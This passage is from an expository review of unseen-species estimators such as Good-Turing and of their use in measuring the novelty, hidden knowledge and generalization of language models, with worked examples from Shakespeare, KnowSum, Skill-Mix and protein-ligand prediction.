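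Real text can be easier than the worst case. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, of which 4,804 are distinct. Orlitsky and colleagues accurately estimated the number of distinct words from a random 20% of the play, a forecast at *t* = 4.

### How many new words a poem should contain

A short new text is far easier to forecast than a second collected works. In 1985, the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found a poem by Shakespeare, known by its opening words "Shall I die?", in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. Thisted and Efron then tested whether its vocabulary was what the known works would predict. The version they used has 429 words, so

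*t* = 429 / 884,647 = 0.000485

expected new words = 14,376 × 0.000485 = 6.97

The next term of the series is only 0.001. Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship*, report that the poem contains nine words that appear nowhere in the known works, or ten in the Oxford edition. If the number of new words follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6.97, nine or more would occur about 27% of the time and ten or more about 17%, so neither count is unusual.

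Thisted and Efron concluded that the poem was consistent with Shakespeare's authorship, which is much weaker than showing that he wrote it. If he did write it, the number of new words had about a 97% chance of falling between 2 and 12. They ran the same test on poems by Jonson, Marlowe and Donne, and only one of these had an unusual number of new words. All of them failed a different test, based on how often they used words of varying rarity. Literary scholars also disputed the attribution, and Time quoted one who called the poem "second-rate, hack work".

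The expected count is useful for measuring novelty because it provides a baseline without a second set of human texts. About 2.1% of the poem's words are new relative to the known works, while 1.6% would be typical for Shakespeare. The expected count also provides a rough test for copying, because a new 429-word text by Shakespeare would contain no new words only about 0.1% of the time. The same calculation works for n-grams, with each distinct n-gram as a species.

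### Repeated words, copied documents and new subjects

These forecasts assume that draws are independent, that the source doesn't change, and that species can be told apart. Efron and Thisted call it crucial that the known sample be typical of the combined old and new material. They would not expect their forecasts to hold if the newly discovered works were all business letters.

Writers tend to repeat an unusual word within a text once they have introduced it, so the draws are not independent. Suppose a poet has written 100 poems of 100 words each. Each poem contains one name that occurs five times in that poem and nowhere else, and all the other words are common throughout the collection. No word occurs exactly once in the collection, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Yet a new name will make up 5% of the words in the next poem.

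Counting poems instead of words solves this problem. Each of the 100 names occurs in exactly one poem, so the forecast for the next poem is 100/100, or one new name. Orlitsky and colleagues' guarantees also cover this kind of count, which records only whether a species is present in each document. How much repetition matters depends on the text. Orlitsky and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the *Hamlet* experiment with consecutive words from the start of the play, but this tests a forecast within a single play, where the author, characters and story stay the same.

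Duplicated documents also lower the estimate, because copying a document turns its singletons into words that appear twice. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 words and 500 singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 5%. If 40% of its documents are then copied once, and the singletons are spread evenly, only 300 singletons remain in a corpus of 14,000 words. The estimate falls to 2.1%, and would fall to zero if every document were copied, although a new, original document is as likely as before to contain unseen words.

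The lower figure may still be right for the next page from a web crawl, since that page could itself be a copy, but it is too low for new writing. Held-out text from the Pile, used as a baseline for n-novelty, had the same flaw.

Removing duplicate documents helps the estimate, but it becomes meaningless if repeat observations of the same species are also removed. In a list that stores each distinct answer only once, every answer is a singleton, so the estimated missing mass is 100% however complete the list is.

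A change of subject usually makes the forecast too low. Suppose the next text by Shakespeare were a 429-word business letter in which 10% of the words were trade terms absent from his known works, each used once. Those terms would add about 43 new words, and the ordinary words would add about six more. The total would be about 49, compared with a forecast of seven. A text on a subject that the corpus covers unusually well could contain fewer new words than forecast.

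### When two words count as one

Sams and Matthews object that Shakespeare's words are hard to count consistently. The counts come from a concordance, an index of every word in his works, which groups words with the same spelling. For example, it treats "bare" as a single word, although "Shall I die?" uses it as a noun and the known works do not. Counting the noun separately would raise the number of new words in the poem. Thisted and Efron also counted the poem's "pass'd" as a word that occurs three times in the known works, but the matching form occurs 45 times.

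Counting different words as one hides new words, and counting one word as several creates false singletons. If 1,000 of Shakespeare's singletons were variant spellings of more common words, the forecast number of new words in the poem would fall from 7.0 to 6.5. This change is small, but the effect can be much larger when the species are facts or answers. Ten answers worded in ten different ways give an estimated missing mass of 100%. If they express only three ideas, which occur six times, three times and once, grouping them by meaning reduces the estimate to 10%. Paraphrases can therefore inflate this estimate, as they inflate n-novelty, unless a separate method first groups equivalent answers.

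Sams and Matthews also argue that uncertainty about which plays Shakespeare wrote could produce an error of about 10% in the forecast for a 15,000-word play. They never published the draft, and Matthews later said it contained major errors. One is in this calculation. Removing three disputed plays reduces both the number of singletons and the total number of words, and these changes push the forecast in opposite directions. The draft adds the two effects to get an error of 22 words, but on its own figures they nearly cancel, and the forecast of 243 new words changes by only about two.

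### Newer estimators

Several recent methods improve on Good-Turing when its assumptions hold. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) showed that the Good-Turing estimate is the first term of a longer formula, which also uses the numbers of species seen twice, three times and so on. The full formula has almost no bias, but its variance is too high for practical use. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a program that searches many equivalent formulas for one with a low expected error on the sample at hand. The resulting estimates had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller, roughly the gain from collecting 25% more data.

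Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good—Turing*, address the broader problem of estimating the probability of every species, including those already seen. Good-Turing works poorly for common species, so users must choose a count above which they switch to ordinary frequencies. Han and colleagues instead fit a single distribution of species probabilities to all the counts, with nothing to tune. They proved that their method is close to the best possible by their measure and that the standard versions of Good-Turing are not. Their method was also more accurate on English text and US Census data.

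McCabe and Huang's method, SENECA, is for samples of only about ten draws. It starts with a guess at the missing mass and an estimate of the number of unseen species, which together describe a possible population. It then calculates how much mass a sample of the same size would miss on average in that population, and adjusts the guess until the two figures match. In the earlier example of ten different answers drawn from 30, this gives a missing mass of 71%, compared with the true 67% and Good-Turing's 100%. But that calculation uses the correct number of unseen answers, 20, which in practice one would have to estimate.

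All three methods still assume independent draws from a fixed source. If they were applied to the words of the 100 poems, each name would still have a count of five, so all three would estimate the missing mass to be close to zero.

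## What unseen-species estimates say about language models

For a language model, "the probability of something unseen" can refer to three quantities, because an output can be missing from the training corpus or from a sample of the model's earlier outputs.

| Quantity | Meaning | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus missing mass | The chance that the next item from the source of the training data is absent from the corpus | Good-Turing, using counts in the corpus |
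| Output missing mass | The chance that the model's next output is absent from a sample of its outputs | Good-Turing, using counts in that sample |
| Novel share | The share of the model's outputs that are absent from the corpus | Look up each output in the corpus and take the proportion |

Only the novel share measures novelty relative to the training data. The corpus missing mass doesn't depend on the model's outputs, and estimating the output missing mass doesn't involve the corpus. A model that copied random sentences from a huge training corpus would have an output missing mass near 100% and a novel share of zero.

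### A thousand outputs

Suppose a model answers the same question 1,000 times, and 250 of its answers occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the output missing mass is 250/1,000, or 25%. Researchers then look up all 1,000 outputs in the training corpus and find 880 of them, so the novel share is 120/1,000, or 12%. The novel share is a simple proportion, so if the outputs are independent, its margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

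Search errors matter far more than that. If the search misses one copy in ten, perhaps because some are paraphrased, the 880 matches imply about 978 copies, and the true novel share is about 2% rather than 12%.

Species statistics are needed to estimate how many distinct novel answers are still to come. Suppose the 120 novel outputs contain 84 different answers, of which 60 occur once, 20 occur twice and 4 occur five times. Good and Toulmin's formula forecasts 60 − 20 + 4 = 44 further novel answers in the next 1,000 outputs, with a standard error of about 9. The 12% figure doesn't show whether those outputs would add many new answers or just repeat these 84.

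### Facts that appear once in training

The corpus missing mass limits how accurate a model can be. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors with a theorem about facts that follow no pattern.

Suppose the training data consists of *N* statements of people's birthdays. The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *N*. The Good-Turing argument shows that this rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source would be about someone whose birthday is not in the data. The model can't work out that person's birthday, but it has learned to imitate a source that states birthdays, so it states one anyway, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

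The theorem also allows for statements of "I don't know", which don't count towards the singletons. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the source each give the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*W*.

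Kalai and colleagues summarize the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% wrong. The corrections can make the guaranteed error rate much lower. With perfect calibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million training statements and about 8% for one million, and for 10,000 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be improved much for large *N*.

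The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, so every false statement the model makes is absent from the corpus. Under these assumptions, the singleton rate also sets a minimum for the novel share, but this novelty is all errors.

The bound depends on the facts being arbitrary. A model that has learned to add can get sums of two ten-digit numbers right, even though its corpus omits nearly all of them. The bound also depends on calibration, which pretraining encourages and post-training can remove, so it applies to models before post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid errors completely by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise saying "I don't know". They argue that chatbots keep guessing because tests reward it, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

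The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording. In a real corpus, an obituary and a biography may give the same birthday in different words. Matching strings would then count two singletons, although the corpus contains one fact stated twice. A singleton rate estimated this way could therefore imply too high an error rate.

### Estimating what a model has not yet listed

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied species statistics to model outputs to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model knows. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

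1. Send the model the same request many times. They asked for 20 theorem names 30,000 times and for 50 diseases 3,000 times.
2. Check each name against outside sources and discard those without a match. The sources were Wikipedia and two mathematical databases for theorems, and a medical catalogue called the Disease Ontology for diseases.
3. Group names that lead to the same web page or catalogue entry, so that "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count as one.
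4. Count how many theorems or diseases occur once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Forecast how many more would turn up in a further sample 100 times as large, using the smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's formula, and add them to the number already seen.

They tested nine models, all of them now old.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
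| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically output only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, though seven of the nine models listed more than half of their estimated total of theorems. They also conclude that counting unseen knowledge can change how models rank. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total.

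### Why a factor of 100 is too far

For theorems, the forecast covers 60 million further names, which is 100 times the original sample of 600,000. Forecasts are reliable only up to about log *n* times the original sample, where *n* is the sample size and the logarithm is natural, so the limit here is about 13 times. The error guarantee depends on *n*^(−1/*t*), where *t* is the ratio of further names to the original sample. The guarantee becomes worthless when this expression reaches 0.25, and at *t* = 100 it is 0.88.

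A forecast can still be accurate when no guarantee covers it. Li and colleagues tested their forecasts by hiding half, two thirds or three quarters of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, which supports forecasts for additional samples up to three times as large as the original. They did not test forecasts for samples 100 times as large.

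Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates stopped growing at a factor of about 80. The formula makes every estimate level off, so this plateau doesn't show that the models had run out of theorems. The formula multiplies the number of singletons by a weight that cannot exceed the number of coin tosses used for smoothing, which was usually eight. The weight is 7.57 at a factor of 80 and 7.65 at a factor of 100. If a sample consisted of 100 theorems seen once each, the forecast at a factor of 100 would be 765 more, whether the model could name a thousand others or a million. They also prove that, for a given number of tosses, the forecast cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the number of items seen.

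The other weights make the forecast unstable. With eight tosses and a factor of 100, each item seen twice lowers the forecast by 26 and each item seen three times raises it by 52, so a few chance repetitions can change the total by hundreds.

This instability could explain several impossible results. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, including theorems. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures are 515 and 478. The estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases altogether. For Qwen2.5 7B, separate forecasts give no further diseases overall but 95 more diseases of particular body parts.

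### Lists are not independent draws

Li and colleagues treat 30,000 lists of 20 names as 600,000 draws, but the names in a list depend on one another. For example, DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 lists. If its names had been independent draws with the same overall frequencies, about a third of the lists would not have included it.

Treating each list as one draw would be safer. If no theorem appeared twice in the same list, the counts of theorems seen once, twice and so on would stay the same, so the forecast would too. But the sample size would fall to 30,000 lists for theorems and 3,000 for diseases, and the logarithms of these numbers are only about 10 and 8.

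Repetition within lists changes the counts. GPT-4o named hepatitis 4,874 times in 3,000 lists. KnowSum adds one to a disease's count for every synonym, so a rare disease that appears in a single list under three names is counted three times. With eight tosses, that disease's contribution to the forecast rises from about 8 to 52.

The sample size may also have differed between models. Four of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's most common theorems each appear about 5,000 times, and seven of its most common diseases each appear 1,086 or 1,087 times. This suggests that its results come from far fewer lists than the other models' do. If so, the number of items it listed is not comparable with theirs.

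### What the totals measure

These estimates reflect how varied a model's answers to one request are, and a model may have learned many theorems that it never lists. The estimated number of theorems for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is more than five times that for DeepSeek-V3, which is about 200 times as large, probably because DeepSeek-V3 gave almost the same list every time. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all increased the estimated total, although none of these changes what the model has learned.

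The checking step also accepted some answers that are not theorems. Mistral 7B's third most common accepted answer was "List of Theorems", which it gave 574 times.

Even an accurate total would not measure how novel a model's outputs are relative to its training data. KnowSum counts a theorem only if an outside source lists it, and many of those sources are the kind of public web pages that developers train on. So the unseen theorems it estimates are probably mostly ones that the model saw in training but has not yet output.

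### Unseen in a batch or undiscovered

The same distinction matters for systems that search for new knowledge. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model generates candidates such as mathematical proofs, a verifier checks them, and the system stores the accepted ones and retrains the model on them. Progress depends on the chance that the next candidate is both valid and absent from the store. A Good-Turing estimate from the current batch gives only the chance that the next candidate is absent from that batch, whether or not it is valid or already stored.

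If 300 of 1,000 candidates occur only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 30%, but the chance of a discovery is zero if earlier rounds have already put every valid proof the model can produce in the store. Conversely, if the model produces the same proof 1,000 times, the estimate is zero, even if that proof was not in the store when the batch began. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore describe Good-Turing as a measure of diversity within a batch.

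The estimated chance of a discovery is the share of candidates that are valid and not in the store. It is calculated like the novel share, but with the store in place of the corpus and an added test of validity. Species forecasts are also limited here because they assume a fixed source, while retraining changes the model after every round.

The proportion is only as accurate as the verifier, whose mistakes matter more as discoveries become rarer. Suppose 40% of candidates are invalid and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those, which is 0.4% of all candidates. If another 0.5% of candidates are real discoveries and the verifier accepts them all, about 44% of the new additions are false. If real discoveries fall to 0.1% of candidates, the false share rises to 80%.

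The output missing mass is still useful for deciding when to stop asking a model the same question. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, stop when another answer would reduce the estimated missing mass by too little to be worth another query. Their method then returns a set of possible answers, including an entry for "everything else" when the correct answer may not have appeared. They distinguish the model's answers from the correct ones because a model that repeats one wrong answer a hundred times has an estimated output missing mass of zero.

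### One fact in a hundred wordings

Paraphrases inflate the estimated missing mass, and they can distort estimates of the total number of species even more. One common estimate of the total, Chao1, uses the number of species seen, *S*, the number seen once, *n*₁, and the number seen twice, *n*₂:

total species ≈ *S* + *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) / (2(*n*₂ + 1))

If a model states one fact in 100 different wordings and each wording counts as a species, there are 100 singletons, and the formula gives 100 + 100 × 99/2 = 5,050 species. If the same outputs are grouped by meaning, there is one species seen 100 times, and the estimate is 1.

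KnowSum can group theorems by web page, but most answers have no such page. McCabe and Huang instead use a small language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. Both directions matter because "Paris" implies "a city in France", but not the reverse. Each answer joins an existing group if the model classifies it as equivalent and otherwise starts a new one.

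In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of groups can matter. They asked a model for short instructions that might improve a prompt and collected 180 for each of five benchmarks. They then grouped the instructions by word overlap, which is the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

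When two instructions needed an overlap of at least 0.5 to be grouped together, nearly every instruction formed its own group. The estimated missing mass stayed close to 100%, as it would if the supply of new instructions were endless. With a threshold of 0.25, the same instructions gave estimated totals of about 191 groups for one benchmark and 550 for another. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply appears limited depends on how finely the instructions are grouped. Because word overlap misses thorough paraphrases, they treat even the looser threshold's estimates of missing mass as upper limits.

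Their samples also show the problem with ignoring dependence between draws. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, the estimated total was 337 instructions. The 180 instructions came from three runs, and leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. When they resampled whole runs to measure the uncertainty, the lower limit was 23. Using a stronger model to propose instructions raised the estimate to 1,061. The total therefore estimates how many instructions a particular model would propose, not how many useful instructions exist.

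### When there are only fifteen answers

Researchers often collect only a few answers to each question, so every singleton matters. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning. Saudi Arabia appeared eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each.

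The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. One more singleton would raise it to 27%, and one fewer would lower it to 13%. To compare five methods, Vipulanandan and colleagues assumed a true missing mass of 21%, made up of 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each. The methods gave estimates between 17% and 25%.

Estimating the number of meanings is harder. The assumed population has 27 meanings, and the sample shows six. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simple correction that divides the number of meanings seen by the estimated share of the probability they cover. Here that gives 6/0.8 = 7.5, which is far too low, because 15 answers contain almost no information about the 21 rare meanings that were not seen. The paper proposes a combined estimator to address the weaknesses of such formulas. *Mind the Unseen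 Mass* (2026) adds information about how strongly the answers imply one another.

Vipulanandan and colleagues also forecast how many new meanings five more answers would bring. The expected number in their assumed population is 1.03, and the reported forecasts range from 0.83 to 5.8. However, the two highest, 2.25 and 5.8, come from methods that estimate the total number of unseen meanings, which is 21, so both are too low.

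Their own method moves an estimate towards the middle of its possible range, and moves it further when more of the observed groups are singletons. Its forecast of 1.02 appears to be the best in this example because it starts from their reported Good-Toulmin forecast of 1.00, which includes only the first term of the formula. Subtracting the second term, 2 × (1/3)², reduces that forecast to 0.78. Their method then gives about 0.80, slightly worse than the existing smoothed method's 0.83. The example therefore doesn't show that their correction is better, though they also report more stable results across 360 experiments with artificial data and text collections.

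## From novelty measurements to claims about generalization

A model generalizes if it can handle cases that its training data doesn't cover. A novelty score can't show this by itself, because random text is novel too. The answers also have to be correct, and the cases have to differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task. For example, a reworded riddle scores as novel by n-gram overlap, but a model that has memorized the original can still answer it. Conversely, a problem that asks for the sum of two ten-digit numbers may differ from a training example only in its digits, but a model that repeats the old answer will get it wrong.

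### Counting combinations instead of searching for them

A correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before must be new. For more ordinary tasks, researchers can sometimes show that a model can do more things than its training corpus could contain examples of. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tried this by asking models to combine randomly chosen language skills in a short passage. It used 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Each request names *k* skills and one topic, and allows at most *k* − 1 sentences. In a passage about dueling that had to combine four skills, GPT-4 called the duel "this dance with steel" (a metaphor) and blamed any defeat on uneven ground (self-serving bias).

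A judge, usually GPT-4 itself, gives a point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. A combination counts as a success if at least one of three attempts gets full marks.

The next step is to estimate how often such combinations occur in ordinary text. Yu and colleagues sampled three-sentence passages from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, and had GPT-4 check each one for a random skill or topic. After dropping the 17 most common skills, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages (*s*) and an average topic in at most 0.22% (*t*). The collection has fewer than 50 billion sentences (*L*). If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of passages per combination is at most

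*B* = *s*ᵏ × *t* × *L*

If there are *C* possible combinations, the corpus contains at most *B* × *C* of them, and a model with a success rate of α can handle α × *C*. Even if the model succeeds on every combination in the corpus, at least 1 − *B*/α of its successes are on combinations that the corpus lacks. That share is more than a third if α is more than 1.5 times *B*.

| | Five skills | Six skills |
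|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations (*C*) | 3.1 billion | 41 billion |
| *B* | 0.068 | 0.00098 |
| Most combinations the corpus could contain | 210 million | 40 million |
| GPT-4's success rate (α) | 12% | 8% |
| Combinations GPT-4 could handle | 370 million | 3.3 billion |
| Minimum unseen share | 43% | 99% |

With four skills, *B* is 4.7, so the corpus could contain every combination several times and the argument fails. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a model that only mimics its training text. They found no similar evidence for the other models they tested.

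### How much error the calculation can absorb

The formula raises the skill frequency to the fifth or sixth power, so small errors in that frequency can substantially change the result. The table shows the success rate GPT-4 would need for more than a third of its successes to be unseen combinations, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Five skills (GPT-4: 12%) | Six skills (GPT-4: 8%) |
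|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.15% |
| Skills are 10% more common | 16% | 0.26% |
| The corpus is ten times as large | Over 100% | 1.5% |
| Skills and topics are more common in longer passages | 57% | 5.3% |
| Topics don't count | Over 100% | 67% |

GPT-4's training corpus could well be larger than RedPajama, which is a stand-in because OpenAI has not released the actual data. Passage length matters because Yu and colleagues measured the frequencies in three-sentence passages, while the answers could have four sentences for five skills and five sentences for six skills. The fourth row assumes that the frequencies grow in proportion to passage length.

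The five-skill result fails under every change. The six-skill result holds under all but the last, so the calculation can't show that GPT-4 combined six skills that had never appeared together. They may have appeared together in a text on another topic, and the model may only have changed the topic.

The success rates are also based on very few passages. GPT-4 attempted 100 random combinations for each number of skills, but the 12% and 8% rates exclude combinations that included any of the 17 common skills. On average, that would leave about 39 five-skill combinations and 32 six-skill ones, so the rates represent about five successes for five skills and two or three for six. Five successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%, which makes the five-skill result inconclusive even without the other problems. For six skills, the lower limit is about 1%, well above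 0.15%.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, because larger groups would take too much computation. But pairs can look almost independent when groups of six are not. Suppose one passage in a thousand is unusually rich in skills, with a 10% chance of containing each one. Pairs of skills would be only about 4% more common than independence predicts, which a check could easily miss. Groups of six would be more than 100 times as common. This would raise *B* to 0.11, and GPT-4's 8% would then show nothing. Such a passage would contain about eight skills in three sentences, which is a lot, but real text could cluster skills in less extreme ways.

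Grading errors could have a similar effect. If the judge wrongly gave full marks to 3% of passages, and its errors were independent, about 9% of combinations would count as successes after three attempts. Yu and colleagues had five language researchers grade five of GPT-4's four-skill passages, and found that GPT-4's grades differed from the human average by about as much as the humans differed from one another. This is reassuring about typical grades, but five passages are too few to measure an error rate of a few percent. The human graders were also stricter than GPT-4 about whether a passage made sense.

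The six-skill result therefore suggests that GPT-4 could produce new combinations of skills and topics, but the evidence depends on two or three passages and an untested assumption about how skills cluster.

### Teaching models to combine skills

Later work has used Skill-Mix with training data that researchers control. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on 13,957 GPT-4 passages, each containing one to three skills. The passages that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The team then tested the models on combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic and physical common sense.

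With three of these held-out skills, success rates rose from 4% to 37% for Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and from 8% to 49% for a Mistral model. The single-skill training passages did include the held-out skills, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as absent from the training passages, so the experiment tests new combinations of familiar skills. Practice with individual skills doesn't explain the gain, because Llama 2 reached just 5% when trained only on single-skill passages. The gain also doesn't seem to come from GPT-4 favouring text that resembles its own, since the findings held with Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

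The combinations were absent from the extra training data but probably not from the pretraining data. For three skills, *B* is about 330, so a corpus like RedPajama could contain each combination hundreds of times. Longer combinations are more likely to be new, and Llama 2 still struggled with them, succeeding 9% of the time with four held-out skills and 2% with five.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses a similar design with a newer Llama model and GPT-5 as the judge. It trains the model on two logical skills separately, never with both in the same example, and then tests it on requests that need both.

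### Accuracy plotted against distance

Another way to test generalization is to group test items by distance from the closest training example and compare accuracy across groups. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) does this for AI systems that predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. Drug designers need such predictions because many drugs are ligands.

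The researchers tested AlphaFold3 and three similar systems on 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the systems' training cutoff in September 2021. A prediction was a success if it placed the ligand within about 0.2 nanometres of its true position and also got its distances to the surrounding protein right. All four systems were less accurate on structures that were less similar to the training data. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, puts the success rate for the least familiar structures at about 20%. Few structures are that unfamiliar. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, in a version of the benchmark that leaves out very common ligands, lists 76 structures in the least similar group and 477 in the most similar.

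The choice of distance made a large difference. Škrinjar and colleagues multiplied two scores: how well the protein's binding pocket matches the pocket in a training structure, and how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features when bound. AlphaFold3's developers had used cut-offs based on the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure (which atoms it contains and how they are connected). These cut-offs can class a structure as novel even when a similar ligand sits in the same position in a similar pocket. Release dates are not enough to establish novelty either, because 75% of the ligands in the newer structures scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data.

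Even at similarity scores between 30 and 40, the proteins shared on average more than 60% of their sequence with the closest training structure, and the systems usually found the right pocket. They struggled to place a ligand in a familiar pocket when its pose was unlike those in the training data. A similarity measure based on proteins alone would not have revealed this.

Škrinjar and colleagues also tested a method that copies the ligand's position from the closest training structure and makes small adjustments. For familiar structures, it was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold3, especially when only the ligand's position was scored. The copying method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the correct answer to find the closest training structure. Still, its results show that success on familiar structures is weak evidence of generalization.

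Distance to a single nearest neighbour also doesn't show how many looser matches exist. Many of the successes on unfamiliar structures involved ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, often in quite different proteins. When the researchers removed these ligands, accuracy fell more steadily with distance. They conclude that the systems largely memorize ligand positions. But a system that had learned general rules that work only near its training examples would produce much the same curve.

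*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports better results for unfamiliar ligands. On 489 structures of one enzyme, three AI systems put the centre of the ligand within 0.25 nanometres of the right place 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 80% for a conventional program. But this measure ignores the ligand's orientation, and a chemically new ligand can still bind in a familiar position, so the finding is compatible with the steep decline that Škrinjar and colleagues found for new positions. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found, on a separate benchmark, that new positions remain difficult. According to the blog post *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, two later systems, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, have the same weakness.

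### When familiar items are also easier

If a model's accuracy falls as test items get farther from its training data, that doesn't prove that familiarity causes success, because unfamiliar items may be harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

Suppose a test has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and 90 of the easy problems and 50 of the hard ones have duplicates in the training data. A model solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not they have duplicates.

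| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | 72 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 82 of 140 (59%) |
| Without duplicates | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The gap is 29 points even though the duplicates have no effect. Comparing problems of equal difficulty removes the gap. But CodeForces rates difficulty by the performance of human competitors, who may find a problem easy because they have practised similar ones. If the same problems are familiar to people and models, adjusting for difficulty could also hide part of a real effect.

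To check whether unfamiliar structures are inherently harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based docking program the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the unfamiliar ligands were no harder to place once the protein's shape was known. However, the AI systems have to predict that shape too, and the docking program also did worse on unfamiliar structures when it was given AlphaFold3's predicted proteins. Some of the AI systems' decline could therefore occur because unfamiliar complexes involve protein shapes that are harder to predict.

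### Tracing answers to word pairs in the corpus

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) compares language models' performance with how often the training data connects a question to its answer. It uses embeddings to pair n-grams from questions with related n-grams from answers, then counts how often both parts of a pair occur in the same document in the Pile. If "capital of France" occurred in 1,000 documents and 600 of those also contained "Paris", the estimated probability of "Paris" given "capital of France" would be 0.6. Unlike an ordinary n-gram search, this method can link words that are far apart in a document.

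Pythia models with more than 410 million parameters generally did better on translation, trivia questions, exam questions and school mathematics when the test items had more of these pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because the models recalled the pairs or because more relevant training data taught them something more general.

To separate these, they ranked the pairs once by their probability in the corpus and once by the probability the model gave them, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They call this agreement distributional memorization and treat a lack of it as generalization. The correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions and rose with model size. It was lower for exam questions, where it fell as models grew. It was not significant for translation or mathematics.

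The trivia result is good evidence that factual recall depends on how often a fact appears in training. The evidence for generalization in mathematics is much weaker because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also show no correlation with the corpus, and by this definition it would count as generalizing. Wang and colleagues also report that larger models produced more translation pairs that never occur together in the Pile. Those pairs are evidence of generalization only where the translations are correct. Translation quality improved with model size, but the paper doesn't show whether the new pairs were correct.

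Wang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt's instructions to make them either more or less similar to the training data. On trivia questions, all five models did better with the more familiar instructions, by 0.3 to 19 points. On mathematics, they did better with the less familiar ones, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points. The comparison used one pair of instructions per task, so the small differences in mathematics could reflect the particular wording.

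### Removing similar data and retraining

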